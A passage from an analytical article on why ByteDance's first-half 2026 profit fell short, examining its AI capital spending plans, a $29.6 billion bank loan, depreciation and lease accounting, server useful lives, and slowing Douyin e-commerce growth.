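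The $20 billion therefore very probably excludes changes in the value of preferred shares, and comparing it with the $42 billion for 2025 is reasonable. It is about as likely as not that it also excludes option costs. Li's measure excludes them, but The Information's may not. The Information's $42 billion is lower than Bloomberg's $50 billion, which is consistent with only Bloomberg's sources having excluded them. ByteDance raised its option price by almost 15% in April 2026. If the $20 billion includes option costs, part of the $6 billion to $9 billion shortfall may have come from ByteDance's rising share price.

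## How much ByteDance spends on AI and how it pays

No outlet has reported what ByteDance spent on AI in the first half of 2026. Its reported plans for capital expenditure in 2026 grew quickly, from 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in December 2025 to more than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) by 9 May. On 27 May, Bloomberg reported that the company was discussing as much as $70 billion. Because only five weeks of the half-year remained, the $30 billion plan is the better guide to spending through June, and the $70 billion that most articles quote has little bearing on the half-year profit.

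### The plans in order

| Reported | Amount | For which year | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 80 billion yuan ($11 billion) | 2024 | Outside estimate of spending |
| 2025 | over 150 billion yuan ($21 billion) | 2025 | Budget, later described as money spent |
| December 2025 | 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) | 2026 | Preliminary plan |
| 9 May 2026 | over 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) | 2026 | Raised plan |
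| 27 May 2026 | up to $70 billion | 2026 | Under discussion |
| By September 2026 | possibly $100 billion | 2027 | Idea that depends on business conditions |

The 2024 figure of 80 billion yuan is an estimate by outside researchers, reported in Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom*. 丁 (2026) states the same figure as fact in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*.

Two people told Reuters that ByteDance had "earmarked" more than 150 billion yuan for capital spending in 2025, according to ThePrint's *ByteDance plans $20 billion capex in 2025, mostly on AI, sources say* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025), which relays a December Financial Times report on the 2026 plan, describes about 150 billion yuan as money ByteDance had spent in 2025. This second figure is the closest to a reported total of actual spending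 rather than a budget, although the year still had a week left.

The two descriptions of 2025 also differ in scope. Reuters' sources described all capital expenditure, "much of which" was for AI, while the December figure covers only AI infrastructure. If both are right, ByteDance's total capital expenditure in 2025 was higher than 150 billion yuan.

ByteDance's December plan for 160 billion yuan of capital expenditure in 2026 was preliminary, according to both EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* and Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026). Feng's two sources said in May that the plan had risen to more than 200 billion yuan. That would raise the planned increase over 2025's 150 billion yuan from 7% to at least 33%.

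Bloomberg's $70 billion is the top of a range under discussion, not a budget. Rallies' *ByteDance Proposes $70 B AI Capex, Amplifying Competition with Microsoft* adds that ByteDance reviews the figures every quarter and could raise spending to $100 billion in 2027 if the economy is favourable. 丁 gives a similar condition for the $100 billion. Many shorter reports omit these conditions, which makes the number look like a commitment.

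### Two numbers that mislead

Bloomberg wrote that the spending under discussion was "more than double last year's". That would be a true but odd description if ByteDance spent 150 billion yuan in 2025, because $70 billion is more than triple that, so the reporter was almost certainly not using that figure.

Two retellings of the Bloomberg article, by Rallies and AESOP Academy (2026), put ByteDance's 2025 capital expenditure at about $25 billion, a figure that probably comes from the article itself. The $70 billion figure is 2.8 times that. At the exchange rates used in the reports on the 2025 budget and the December plan, $25 billion was 173 billion to 182 billion yuan, which is compatible with a budget of "over 150 billion". A higher figure also makes sense because total capital expenditure should exceed spending on AI infrastructure. Bloomberg's phrase may instead describe the whole range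 of options, with $70 billion the highest. In that case, the lowest would have been somewhere above $50 billion.

Some retellings give $89 billion instead of $70 billion, almost certainly because somebody mislabelled a figure in Singapore dollars as US dollars. ifeng's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026) converts a ByteDance loan of 29.6 billion US dollars into 37.6 billion Singapore dollars. At that rate, 70 billion US dollars is 88.9 billion Singapore dollars.

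### Did the $70 billion become the plan?

The reported figure for ByteDance's planned spending rose from $30 billion to $70 billion in 18 days, but the change may have taken much longer inside the company. Feng's sources described an approved or nearly approved plan, while Bloomberg's described a debate about replacing it. Both accounts can be accurate, but the outcome of the debate is less clear.

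When news of the loan broke in September, reports still said ByteDance was "considering" up to $70 billion. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, which summarizes a report by the rating agency Moody's, uses the stronger word "planning", but also gives the figure as "up to" $70 billion.

*Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, offers indirect evidence of how much ByteDance plans to spend. Rhodium expects Chinese AI capital expenditure to grow by 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan, an increase of about 473 billion. It names ByteDance's "upgraded" plan as the largest single contributor to that growth. If ByteDance's spending rose only from 150 billion to 200 billion yuan, it would supply just 50 billion of the increase. Several much larger increases would then have to come from elsewhere,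 so ByteDance could hardly be the largest contributor. Rhodium therefore probably assumed that ByteDance would spend well over 200 billion yuan.

Rhodium may not have assumed the full $70 billion for ByteDance either. That sum is about 470 billion yuan, half of Rhodium's total. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in six months. If they kept up that pace for a year, their spending and ByteDance's would leave almost nothing in the total for Huawei and China's three big telecom companies, which Rhodium also counts. This argument is rough, because the 208 billion includes spending unrelated to AI, and because Rhodium describes its sample as 13 listed firms, which would exclude the privately held ByteDance.

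ByteDance may not reach $70 billion in spending this year. If it had spent half of the May plan, or $15 billion, by the end of June, it would have to spend $55 billion between July and December while chips are scarce. That is more than twice what it spent in all of 2025.

No newer figure for 2026 seems to have appeared by early December. The outlook for 2027 has worsened. In November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and three sources told Reuters that AI investment by Chinese cloud providers would probably slow, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). ByteDance had not decided how much of its budget to move to domestic chips. Before that news, Moody's expected spending by leading Chinese technology companies to rise by $25 billion in 2027. If that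 total includes ByteDance, an increase from $70 billion to $100 billion by ByteDance alone would fit the forecast only if other companies cut their spending.

### What the money buys

ByteDance set aside 85 billion yuan for AI processors, or 53% of the 160 billion yuan in the December plan. The newspaper's sources warned that the amount could change, because ByteDance did not know which Nvidia chips it would be able to buy.

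Washington had approved exports to China of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, but Beijing had not allowed local companies to import it by the time Feng reported in May. Rhodium Group cites shipments from August onwards, so any H200s ByteDance received from those shipments arrived after the first half.

In the meantime ByteDance bought Chinese chips, and Feng writes that the raised plan gives them a larger share of the budget. Huawei and Cambricon are long-standing suppliers. In June, Liu (2026) reported in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?* that ByteDance had also bought tens of thousands of processors "at a favourable price" from Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Shanghai firm, and was talking to other small chipmakers. Because of its size, ByteDance can evidently get discounts from firms that badly want a famous buyer, but it also has to deal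 with their early problems, and Liu notes that it's uncertain whether they can deliver in quantity.

ByteDance is also designing its own chips. *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of July, the company wanted an AI processor ready within months and the American chip company Qualcomm was helping it find a factory. The title's "entirely" is too strong, since ByteDance still had an Nvidia budget for 2027 in December. AESOP Academy also mentions that ByteDance planned to buy millions of Qualcomm chips for AI agents, software that carries out tasks for users. *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026) describes Qualcomm's products as parts for *inference*, which means running a trained model, for example to answer a question typed into Doubao. Inference usually demands less of a single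 chip than training does, so a company with hundreds of millions of users can save a lot by doing it on cheaper hardware.

ByteDance has to pay to design its own chips long before they replace any it buys, and it needs a manufacturer to make them. AsiaOne reports that the latest US rules make it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC and Samsung, the leading manufacturers outside China, and that SMIC, the largest Chinese manufacturer, has had trouble expanding. ByteDance still plans to spend more on its own chips in 2027.

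Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*, reports that ByteDance is preparing to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.9 billion) a year by 2030 on substrates, the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of a computer. That is surprisingly high, since it is more than ByteDance set aside for all AI processors in the December plan, and a substrate is only one component of a processor. Either ByteDance expects to make chips on an enormous scale or the figure covers more than substrates. Either way, it has no bearing on the first half of 2026.

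One of Feng's two sources attributed the increase from 160 billion to 200 billion yuan to the higher price of memory and the company's growing commitment to AI. So part of the extra 40 billion yuan pays for higher prices rather than more computers, though neither source said how much.

ByteDance intended to spend about half of its 2025 budget outside China, mainly on data centres and networking equipment, according to ThePrint. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* lists a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland. The Thai project would use up most of the $30 billion planned in May if ByteDance paid for it in one year, so the cost must be spread over several years or shared with partners. Adding the $25 billion to the $30 billion would count some of the money twice.

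### Spending outside the capital budget

ByteDance occupies about a fifth of all data-centre capacity in China and rents most of it from other companies, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in ServerNews's *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). SemiAnalysis puts the country's total at more than 24 gigawatts, so ByteDance's share is nearly 5 gigawatts. Not all of that serves AI, because Douyin needs servers too.

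By renting machines abroad, typically in Southeast Asia, a Chinese company could use Nvidia's best chips even if it could not import them. SiliconANGLE reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to do more of this as a fallback. The November rules targeted this practice, and *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) describes them as an attempt to close a workaround. They came too late to affect the first half, but the rent ByteDance paid before then may well have been large.

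Capital expenditure plans mostly cover what a company buys. If ByteDance owns a server but rents the space that houses it, the budget includes the server, and the rent is usually an additional cost. If it rents the server too, the budget may include neither. Total AI spending is therefore higher than the capital expenditure figures, by an unknown amount. This also distorts comparisons between companies, because one that builds its own data centres will seem to spend more than one that rents the same capacity.

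Pay is the least-known part of ByteDance's AI spending. Guan, Qu and Wang (2026), in *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race*, credit the company's lead partly to its pursuit of top talent, but ByteDance doesn't publish what its AI staff earn. Even an insider might struggle to give a single number. 丁 reports that in the summer of 2026 ByteDance split up Feishu, its workplace messaging app, and moved the pieces into the Doubao product team and Volcano Engine. The people who worked on Feishu presumably now count as staff of AI units, so a comparison of AI payrolls before and after the move would show a jump even if ByteDance had hired nobody.

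### The $29.6 billion loan

In June 2026 ByteDance asked banks for a loan of about $20 billion. Deccan Chronicle's *ByteDance Seeks $20 Billion In Its Largest-Ever Offshore Loan* (2026), a Bloomberg story, gave the proposed term as three years, extendable to five. By early September banks had offered more than $30 billion, and ByteDance raised the amount to $29.6 billion. Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase coordinated the deal. The loan was the second-largest dollar loan in Asia in 2026, after one of $40 billion to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and nearly three times the $10.8 billion that ByteDance had borrowed from about 20 lenders in 2024.

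The interest rate is SOFR plus 0.68 percentage points. SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, is the average rate at which financial firms lend each other dollars overnight against US government bonds, and it changes daily. The 0.68-point margin compensates the lenders for the risk that ByteDance won't repay. The margin on the previous offshore loan was 0.85 points. On $29.6 billion, the lower margin saves about $50 million a year, a trivial sum for ByteDance.

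The loan's lower interest margin is more useful evidence. Banks lending this much normally examine the borrower's accounts, including those that aren't public. They offered ByteDance more than it accepted, at a lower margin than before, after the weakest first half for Asian lending in 16 years. Whatever they saw of its recent profit did not deter them, which fits a small fall much better than a collapse. But banks care about whether a borrower can repay, not whether its profit margin has slipped from 22% to 17%.

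If SOFR were 3.5% and ByteDance drew the whole loan, its total interest would be about $1.2 billion a year ($29.6 billion × 4.18%). This interest cannot have reduced first-half profit, because the loan did not yet exist.

It is not certain that ByteDance has received the $29.6 billion loan. Dina's headline says that the company "raises" the money, but the article explains that the banks were still confirming their shares and that nobody had signed. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026) said the same on 4 September. Three days later, Caixin's *ByteDance Gets $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Ambitions* (2026) cited a source close to the company who described the deal as being finalized. ifeng wrote on 15 September that ByteDance had obtained the loan, but did not mention a signature. No report of the signing seems to have appeared since. Loans that reach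 this stage rarely fail, so ByteDance probably signed it in the autumn without announcing it.

The loan's stated purpose is "general corporate purposes", which permits almost anything, including repaying the 2024 loan or buying back shares. Caixin presents the loan as money for AI, and Dina takes the phrase to mean data centres in practice. They are probably right about most of the money, partly because the loan is in dollars and was raised abroad. ByteDance earns most of its revenue in yuan, and China restricts the movement of money out of the country, so it is easier to pay for a data centre in Thailand with this loan than with profits from Douyin.

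### Why profit is not the same as cash

| | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net profit | $20 billion | First half of 2026 | Reported by The Information |
| Bank loan | $29.6 billion | Arranged in September 2026 | No signing reported |
| Capital expenditure, May plan | over $30 billion | All of 2026 | Plan |
| Capital expenditure, highest figure | up to $70 billion | All of 2026 | Under discussion |

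ByteDance's $20 billion profit covers half a year and its $30 billion May plan covers a full year, so the difference between them doesn't show how much it borrowed. Half of the plan is $15 billion, which is less than the half-year profit. More importantly, profit is calculated after deducting some costs that use no cash and before deducting some cash payments.

Leaving tax aside, the $50,000 oven in the bakery example lowered the half-year profit by only $5,000, to $15,000. But the bakery's bank balance fell by $30,000, because $20,000 came in from selling bread and $50,000 went out for the oven. A profitable bakery can run out of money this way. In the next six months, the bakery deducts another $5,000 for the oven and again reports a profit of $15,000, but its bank balance rises by $20,000 because it has already paid for the oven.

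ByteDance's profit is lowered by a deduction for part of the cost of servers it bought in earlier years. That deduction takes no cash, so the cash its business brings in is probably higher than its profit. ByteDance also pays in full for new servers, and under its May spending plan it could have paid for all of its first-half equipment without borrowing.

ByteDance's profit would not cover $70 billion of spending. If it earned another $20 billion in the second half, its profit for the year would be $40 billion, which is $30 billion short. The loan is almost exactly that size, but this appears to be a coincidence, because ByteDance first asked for $20 billion and the amount grew when the banks offered more. Its other sources of money include savings from earlier years and the more than $6 billion that a Saudi company agreed in March to pay for its games unit, Moonton.

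Bloomberg's sources said that ByteDance would pay for much of the $70 billion out of the roughly $50 billion it earned in 2025. But ByteDance had already spent $21 billion to $25 billion on equipment in 2025, which would have left $25 billion to $29 billion of that profit, before any share buybacks.

Buyers of scarce chips also often pay in advance, before the spending is recorded as capital expenditure. Tencent, which publishes its accounts, made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related advance payments in the second quarter, according to Rhodium Group, nearly as much as its 59 billion yuan of capital expenditure that quarter. An advance payment reduces cash immediately but doesn't affect profit until the goods arrive and go into use. ByteDance buys the same scarce chips from some of the same suppliers, so it may have paid out far more in the first half than its capital budget suggests, without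 reducing its $20 billion profit.

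## How AI spending lowers net profit

Buying servers lowers profit gradually, while most other AI costs lower it straight away. If ByteDance spreads the cost of its servers over five years, recent purchases added about $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion of depreciation in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. The missing profit is $6 billion to $9 billion. So if AI was the main reason profit fell, most of the drop came from rent, pay and other running costs, and no outlet has reported how large those were.

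### What happens to a dollar

If ByteDance spends one dollar on AI at the start of January 2026, how much that reduces its first-half profit depends on what the dollar buys.

| What the dollar pays for | Deducted from profit, before tax, by 30 June | Deducted later |
|---|---|---|
| A server with a five-year life, in use at once | 10 cents | 90 cents, by the end of 2030 |
| A server still in its crate on 30 June | nothing | the whole dollar, once the server is in use |
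| Six months' rent on a long lease | about a dollar | almost nothing |
| Six months' electricity | a dollar | nothing |
| Six months of a researcher's salary | usually a dollar | usually nothing |
| Advertisements for Doubao that run before July | a dollar | nothing |
| Six months' interest on a loan | usually a dollar | usually nothing |

A company that buys servers evenly through the half-year owns them for three months on average, so by the end of June it has deducted only 5 cents of each dollar spent from its profit. Spending $20 billion on servers would lower first-half profit by $1 billion, the same as spending $1 billion on salaries. Capital expenditure plans, which get most of the press attention, are therefore a poor guide to profit in the same half-year.

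There are some exceptions. Under IFRS, companies must deduct research costs at once, but they must spread some late-stage development costs over several years, once they can show that the product will work and should earn money. They spread the cost of share options over the period that employees must work to earn them. Interest on money borrowed to build a data centre can count as part of the building's cost. Interest probably explains little of the change in ByteDance's profit anyway, because its last big loan before the first half of 2026 dates from 2024 and so affected both half-years being compared.

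Promotion can also lower profit without showing up as a cost. If ByteDance promotes Doubao in Douyin slots that it could have sold to advertisers, it loses the revenue from those slots, and a total of its AI spending would not include that loss.

By the same arithmetic, AI chip purchases can't have caused most of the 70% fall in 2025 profit. In April, Yang's source had blamed the fall partly on this spending. Assuming the equipment has a five-year life, only about $2 billion of the $21 billion that ByteDance spent on AI infrastructure that year would have reached the 2025 accounts, while Yicai estimates that profit fell by more than $20 billion.

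### Rented data centres

In December 2025 EqualOcean, citing the Financial Times, reported that ByteDance was spending billions of dollars leasing data centres abroad. It added that companies typically record such leases as operating expenses, which is wrong for long leases under IFRS.

The rule changed in 2019. A tenant must now record an asset and a debt for every lease of more than 12 months, unless the item is of low value, according to the summary on the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 16 Leases* (2016) page. The asset is the right to use the item, and the debt is the rent still to pay. Under the full text, *International Financial Reporting Standard 16 Leases*, the tenant then depreciates the asset, normally over the term of the lease, and deducts interest on the debt.

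Suppose the bakery leases an oven for three years at $10,000 a year, paid at the end of each year, and the interest rate is 5%. The three payments are worth $27,232 today, so the bakery records an asset and a debt of that amount.

| | Depreciation | Interest | Total deducted | Rent paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $9,077 | $1,362 | $10,439 | $10,000 |
| Year 2 | $9,077 | $930 | $10,007 | $10,000 |
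| Year 3 | $9,077 | $476 | $9,553 | $10,000 |

Over the three years, the bakery deducts $30,000, the same as its total rent, and its first-year deduction is only 4% more than that year's rent. So the mistake in the press accounts barely matters for net profit. It matters more for how costs are labelled, because if an insider reported a jump in ByteDance's depreciation, part of it could come from data centres the company doesn't own.

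Some rented computing is an operating expense. A company can treat leases of 12 months or less that way, and many cloud contracts aren't leases. Under the standard, a contract contains a lease if the customer controls the use of an identified asset. ByteDance has a lease if it rents a particular hall of servers for three years and decides what runs on them. If it buys computing time and the supplier can use whichever machines are free, it is buying a service and deducts the cost as it uses the service. Electricity and staff that the supplier provides as part of a lease normally count as services too, although the customer may choose to treat the whole contract as a lease.

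Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, gained access to the chips through a data centre in Norway run by Nscale, a British cloud company. The arrangement came to light through Nscale's plans to sell shares. Spring accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Whether Spring has a lease or buys a service depends on the terms of the contract.

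Nscale has since signed agreements worth about $3 billion with ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). That news dates from December, and a lease affects profit only once the tenant can use the asset. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) disclosure, for example, lists $183 billion of leases that had not begun by the end of March, and separately lists another $238 billion of commitments, mostly for cloud capacity, servers and other infrastructure.

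### The extra depreciation

The estimate uses a five-year life for each server, equal deductions from profit each year, and purchases spread evenly over time. The deduction is then a tenth of the server's price in each full half-year of use, and a twentieth on average in the half-year when ByteDance buys it.

1. ByteDance spent $21 billion in 2025. All of that equipment was in place by January 2026, so it cost $2.1 billion in the first half.
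2. Half of the $30 billion plan for 2026 is $15 billion. Purchases of that size between January and June would have cost about $0.8 billion. If ByteDance was already following the $70 billion plan, it bought $35 billion of equipment, which would have cost about $1.8 billion.
3. In the first half of 2025, the $10.5 billion of equipment bought in those months cost about $0.5 billion. This has to come off, because the comparison is with that half-year.

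Depreciation therefore rises by $2.3 billion under the smaller plan and $3.3 billion under the larger one. Equipment bought before 2025 doesn't affect the rise, provided ByteDance was still depreciating it in both periods. The lower figure is more likely because the $70 billion plan was only a proposal in late May.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the $6 billion to $9 billion shortfall, because the shortfall is after tax and already allows every cost to grow by 30%, in line with revenue. Equipment from 2024 (an estimated $11 billion) and early 2025 added about $1.6 billion to costs in the first half of 2025, and 30% of that is $0.5 billion. Subtracting this leaves $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion, which would lower net profit by $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion at an assumed tax rate of 20%.

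The table repeats the calculation with a three-year life, and with equipment that goes into use six months after ByteDance buys it.

| Life | Bought in first half of 2026 | Goes into use | Rise in depreciation | Part of the shortfall it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | $15 billion | at once | $2.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Five years | $35 billion | at once | $3.3 billion | $2.3 billion |
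| Three years | $15 billion | at once | $3.9 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Three years | $35 billion | at once | $5.5 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Five years | either amount | six months later | $1.9 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Three years | either amount | six months later | $3.1 billion | $2.1 billion |

In the first row, depreciation explains between a sixth and a quarter of the shortfall. Even with the most extreme row and the smallest shortfall, more than a third remains unexplained. The estimates in the three-year rows are probably too high, because some equipment from 2022 and early 2023 would have become fully depreciated between the two half-years.

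The table includes a delay because companies start depreciating equipment only when it is ready for use. At the end of 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $78.6 billion of assets not yet in service, according to the filing reproduced by edgar.tools (2026). Meta had $50.5 billion under construction out of $233.7 billion of property and equipment, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. At both companies, assets not yet in use made up roughly a third of the year's growth in property and equipment. Much of that is presumably buildings, and ByteDance rents most of its data centres, so a six-month delay may be too long for its servers. But if the delay is that long, nothing ByteDance bought in 2026 affected first-half profit, whichever spending plan it was following.

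The estimate also relies on uncertain spending figures. If ByteDance's capital expenditure in 2025 was $25 billion, as some secondhand accounts say, depreciation would rise by about $0.3 billion more. It would rise by less if part of the money went on buildings, which last for decades. Neither difference would change the result much.

### How long a server lasts

ByteDance doesn't publish how long it assumes its servers will last. Five years is a reasonable guess because it is close to what large American companies use. Meta assumed four to five years in 2023, five in 2024 and 5.5 from January 2025, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. The last change cut Meta's depreciation for 2025 by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to its net income. At 5.5 years, ByteDance's rise in depreciation would be $2.1 billion to $3.0 billion.

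In early 2025, by contrast, Amazon cut the assumed useful life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development (Cooper, 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). It also recorded about $920 million of charges on equipment it had decided to retire early. Buying servers can lower profit suddenly only through a charge of this kind.

Michael Burry, an investor famous for foreseeing the 2008 financial crisis, made the dispute over these lives widely known. He thinks companies need to replace AI chips every two to three years. According to The National Law Review, he estimated that using such short lives would lower the big cloud companies' reported earnings by more than $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers assume four to six years because they have seen chips stay useful for that long. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026)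 reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also disagrees with Burry and argues that better software keeps old hardware productive.

The chips themselves last longer than three years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud business shut down its last P100 chips nine years after Nvidia launched them, and that Microsoft's cloud business retired the V100 eight years after its launch. A P100 that Google bought two years after launch therefore worked for at most seven years. Zeoli also cites an American research cluster that replaced six cards in all, with yearly replacement rates of 0.36% for one type of chip and 0.82% for a newer one.

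But a chip can lose much of its value while it still works. Brightman, a critic cited in Fortune (2026), considers hardware obsolete once its revenue no longer covers the costs of buying, running and financing it. He estimates that AI hardware reaches that point in about three years. Zeoli considers six years a fair lifespan but agrees that chips bring in most of their revenue early. If so, deducting the same share of their purchase cost every year would overstate profit at first.

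Cooper, by contrast, isn't persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. Accounting rules define useful life as the time a particular company expects to use the asset, so two companies can correctly give the same server different lives. A company that sells its servers after three years should also subtract the expected resale price before depreciating them, which narrows the difference in annual depreciation. A company that assumes too long a life has to correct it publicly later.

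ByteDance's reported fall in profit depends on the useful life its own accounts assign to its chips. Burry may be right about the economics, but that wouldn't help explain the fall. If ByteDance depreciates its chips over five years and they are worth running for only three, its true profit was below $20 billion, but the depreciation it recorded was still too small to explain the fall. The three-year rows apply only if ByteDance's accountants chose three years, which would be unusually cautious.

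ByteDance may keep old Nvidia chips for longer than Meta does, because it can't freely buy the newest ones. But its first Chinese processors may become outdated sooner, especially those from small suppliers.

### What could fill the gap

On the five-year estimates, depreciation leaves $4 billion to $8 billion of the shortfall unexplained. At the same 20% tax rate, other costs would have to be about $5 billion to $9 billion higher before tax than they would be with 30% growth to account for the remainder.

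Electricity can't account for much of this. Running one extra gigawatt of computing constantly for six months would cost about $350 million, at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even running two extra gigawatts, a large addition to the nearly five that ByteDance occupies in China, would cost about $700 million.

Pay could account for more. A billion dollars would cover six months' pay for 5,000 additional staff at $400,000 a year each. That is a lot of highly paid researchers, but ByteDance is a huge company competing for expensive hires, and raises for existing staff also add to its pay costs.

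Rent is the most likely of these costs to total several billion dollars. The overseas leases alone cost billions in 2025, and ByteDance also rents most of its data-centre space in China. Rent contributed to the shortfall only to the extent that it grew between the two half-years, and nobody has reported that growth.

At a company spending heavily on AI, costs other than depreciation can account for most of the rise in expenses, as they did at Meta. In the second quarter of 2026 its total expenses rose by 55%, or about $15 billion, to $42 billion, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Depreciation and amortisation (the equivalent charge for assets such as software) rose by 46%, or about $2 billion, to $6.4 billion, Fortune (2026) reports. Even if $3.6 billion of legal charges and severance pay is excluded, depreciation and amortisation made up less than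 a fifth of the increase in expenses. Meta attributed the rest of the growth largely to pay, particularly for AI specialists, and to data-centre running costs, rented cloud computing and fees for using other companies' AI models.

ByteDance may well have the same pattern, but the public figures aren't detailed enough to confirm it. They don't separate AI depreciation from other depreciation, and a clean separation may not be possible, because the same servers can run both the Doubao chatbot and Douyin's video recommendations. They also omit rent, promotion spending and the pay of AI staff, and don't show how much of the remaining shortfall is unrelated to AI. Someone with the full accounts could settle part of this quickly by comparing depreciation, rent and pay in the two half-years.

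### The charges still to come

Most of the estimated rise in depreciation comes from equipment that ByteDance bought in 2025. Spending in 2026 will mainly affect later years. The next table shows the pre-tax depreciation cost of one year of purchases if ByteDance spread them evenly over 2026, used a five-year life and then bought nothing more.

| Half-year | $30 billion bought in 2026 | $70 billion bought in 2026 |
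|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | $0.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Second half of 2026 | $2.3 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Each half-year from 2027 to 2030 | $3.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| First half of 2031 | $2.3 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Second half of 2031 | $0.8 billion | $1.8 billion |

With a three-year life, the deduction for the $70 billion would be $11.7 billion in each half of 2027 and 2028. If ByteDance instead made most of the purchases late in 2026, the 2026 deductions would be smaller, but those from 2027 to 2030 would be the same.

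Meta (2025) warned investors of this delay in its results for the second quarter of 2025, saying that a "sharp acceleration" in depreciation growth would help push up costs in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, its capital expenditure was $31.1 billion, nearly five times its depreciation, so the deductions from its profit will also become much larger.

A charge of $7 billion per half-year would be almost 6% of ByteDance's revenue in the first half of 2026. If revenue grew by another 30%, the same amount would be about 4.5% of revenue in the first half of 2027. The 2027 figure assumes that ByteDance buys no more equipment after 2026, but the company was already considering spending $100 billion in 2027.

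## Other possible causes of the lower profit

AI spending was probably the largest cause of ByteDance's lower profit, but other causes could account for up to about $3.7 billion of the $6 billion to $9 billion shortfall. The best documented of these is slower growth in online shopping on Douyin. The $6 billion sale of the games unit Moonton did not contribute to the shortfall, because the deal had not closed by the end of June.

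The table gives rough after-tax estimates, using an assumed tax rate of 20% and an exchange rate of 6.73 yuan to the dollar. No outlet has published figures of this kind.

| Possible cause | Likely effect on net profit | Part of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Slower sales growth on Douyin | Lower | $0.8–1.5 billion |
| Coupons and support for Douyin merchants | Probably lower | No estimate |
| Subsidies in local services | Either way | Between −$0.6 billion and $0.8 billion |
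| Larger share of revenue from TikTok | Probably lower | Up to $1.4 billion |
| US joint venture | Either way | No estimate |
| Stronger yuan | Higher | None |
| Sale of Moonton | None yet | None |

### Slower growth at Douyin

Shoppers' spending on goods on Douyin grew by nearly 20% in the first half, according to *抖音电商上半年GMV增速近20%，继续放缓但优于大盘*, an August article from the business outlet 36Kr. Growth was 80% in 2023, 46% in 2024 and nearly 30% in 2025. During the "618" shopping festival in June, it was about 19%, below an internal target of 24% to 25%. A Douyin representative called the information inaccurate, but the article gives no corrected figure.

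Huxiu's columnist estimates growth of about 15% for the half-year. Growth in beauty products was similar, at 14.5%, down from 24.1% a year earlier, according to third-party data in a Vogue Business article on Huxiu. But beauty is only one category, and 36Kr's figure for all goods seems to come from inside the company, so it is better than the columnist's estimate. Growth slowed a lot on either figure.

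Weak consumer spending is an obvious reason. Chinese retail sales rose by 1.3% in the first half, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Total Retail Sales of Consumer Goods in the First Half of 2026*. Douyin was still taking sales from other shops, but the market had almost stopped growing.

Slower sales growth lowers ByteDance's margin if the company has hired staff and bought advertising for a bigger business. KrASIA's *Douyin E-commerce misses first-half GMV target amid growth slowdown* reports that Douyin sold 1.4 trillion yuan of goods in the first half of 2024. Growth of 30% would have raised that to about 1.8 trillion yuan a year later. If ByteDance planned for another 25% in 2026 and got 15% to 20%, sales were 90 billion to 180 billion yuan below plan. If it keeps a tenth of what shoppers pay, as commissions and advertising, its revenue was $1.4 billion to $2.7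 billion lower than planned.

With costs unchanged, that would have reduced net profit by $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion. It explains only $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion of the shortfall, because the shortfall is measured against ByteDance's actual revenue.

The tenth is a guess, and so is the 25% plan for the whole half-year. The estimate may also be too high because ByteDance's revenue may have slowed less than its merchants' sales. The make-up brand INTO YOU complains in the Vogue Business article that its advertising on Douyin brings in fewer sales per yuan than before, so ByteDance collects more advertising money for each sale.

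ByteDance also spent money to keep shoppers buying. 36Kr reports that a Douyin coupon for a 2,000-yuan purchase rose from 200 yuan in 2025 to 300 yuan in 2026, and that Douyin added coupons for purchases of up to 6,000 yuan. 36Kr doesn't give the total cost or how much of it merchants paid.

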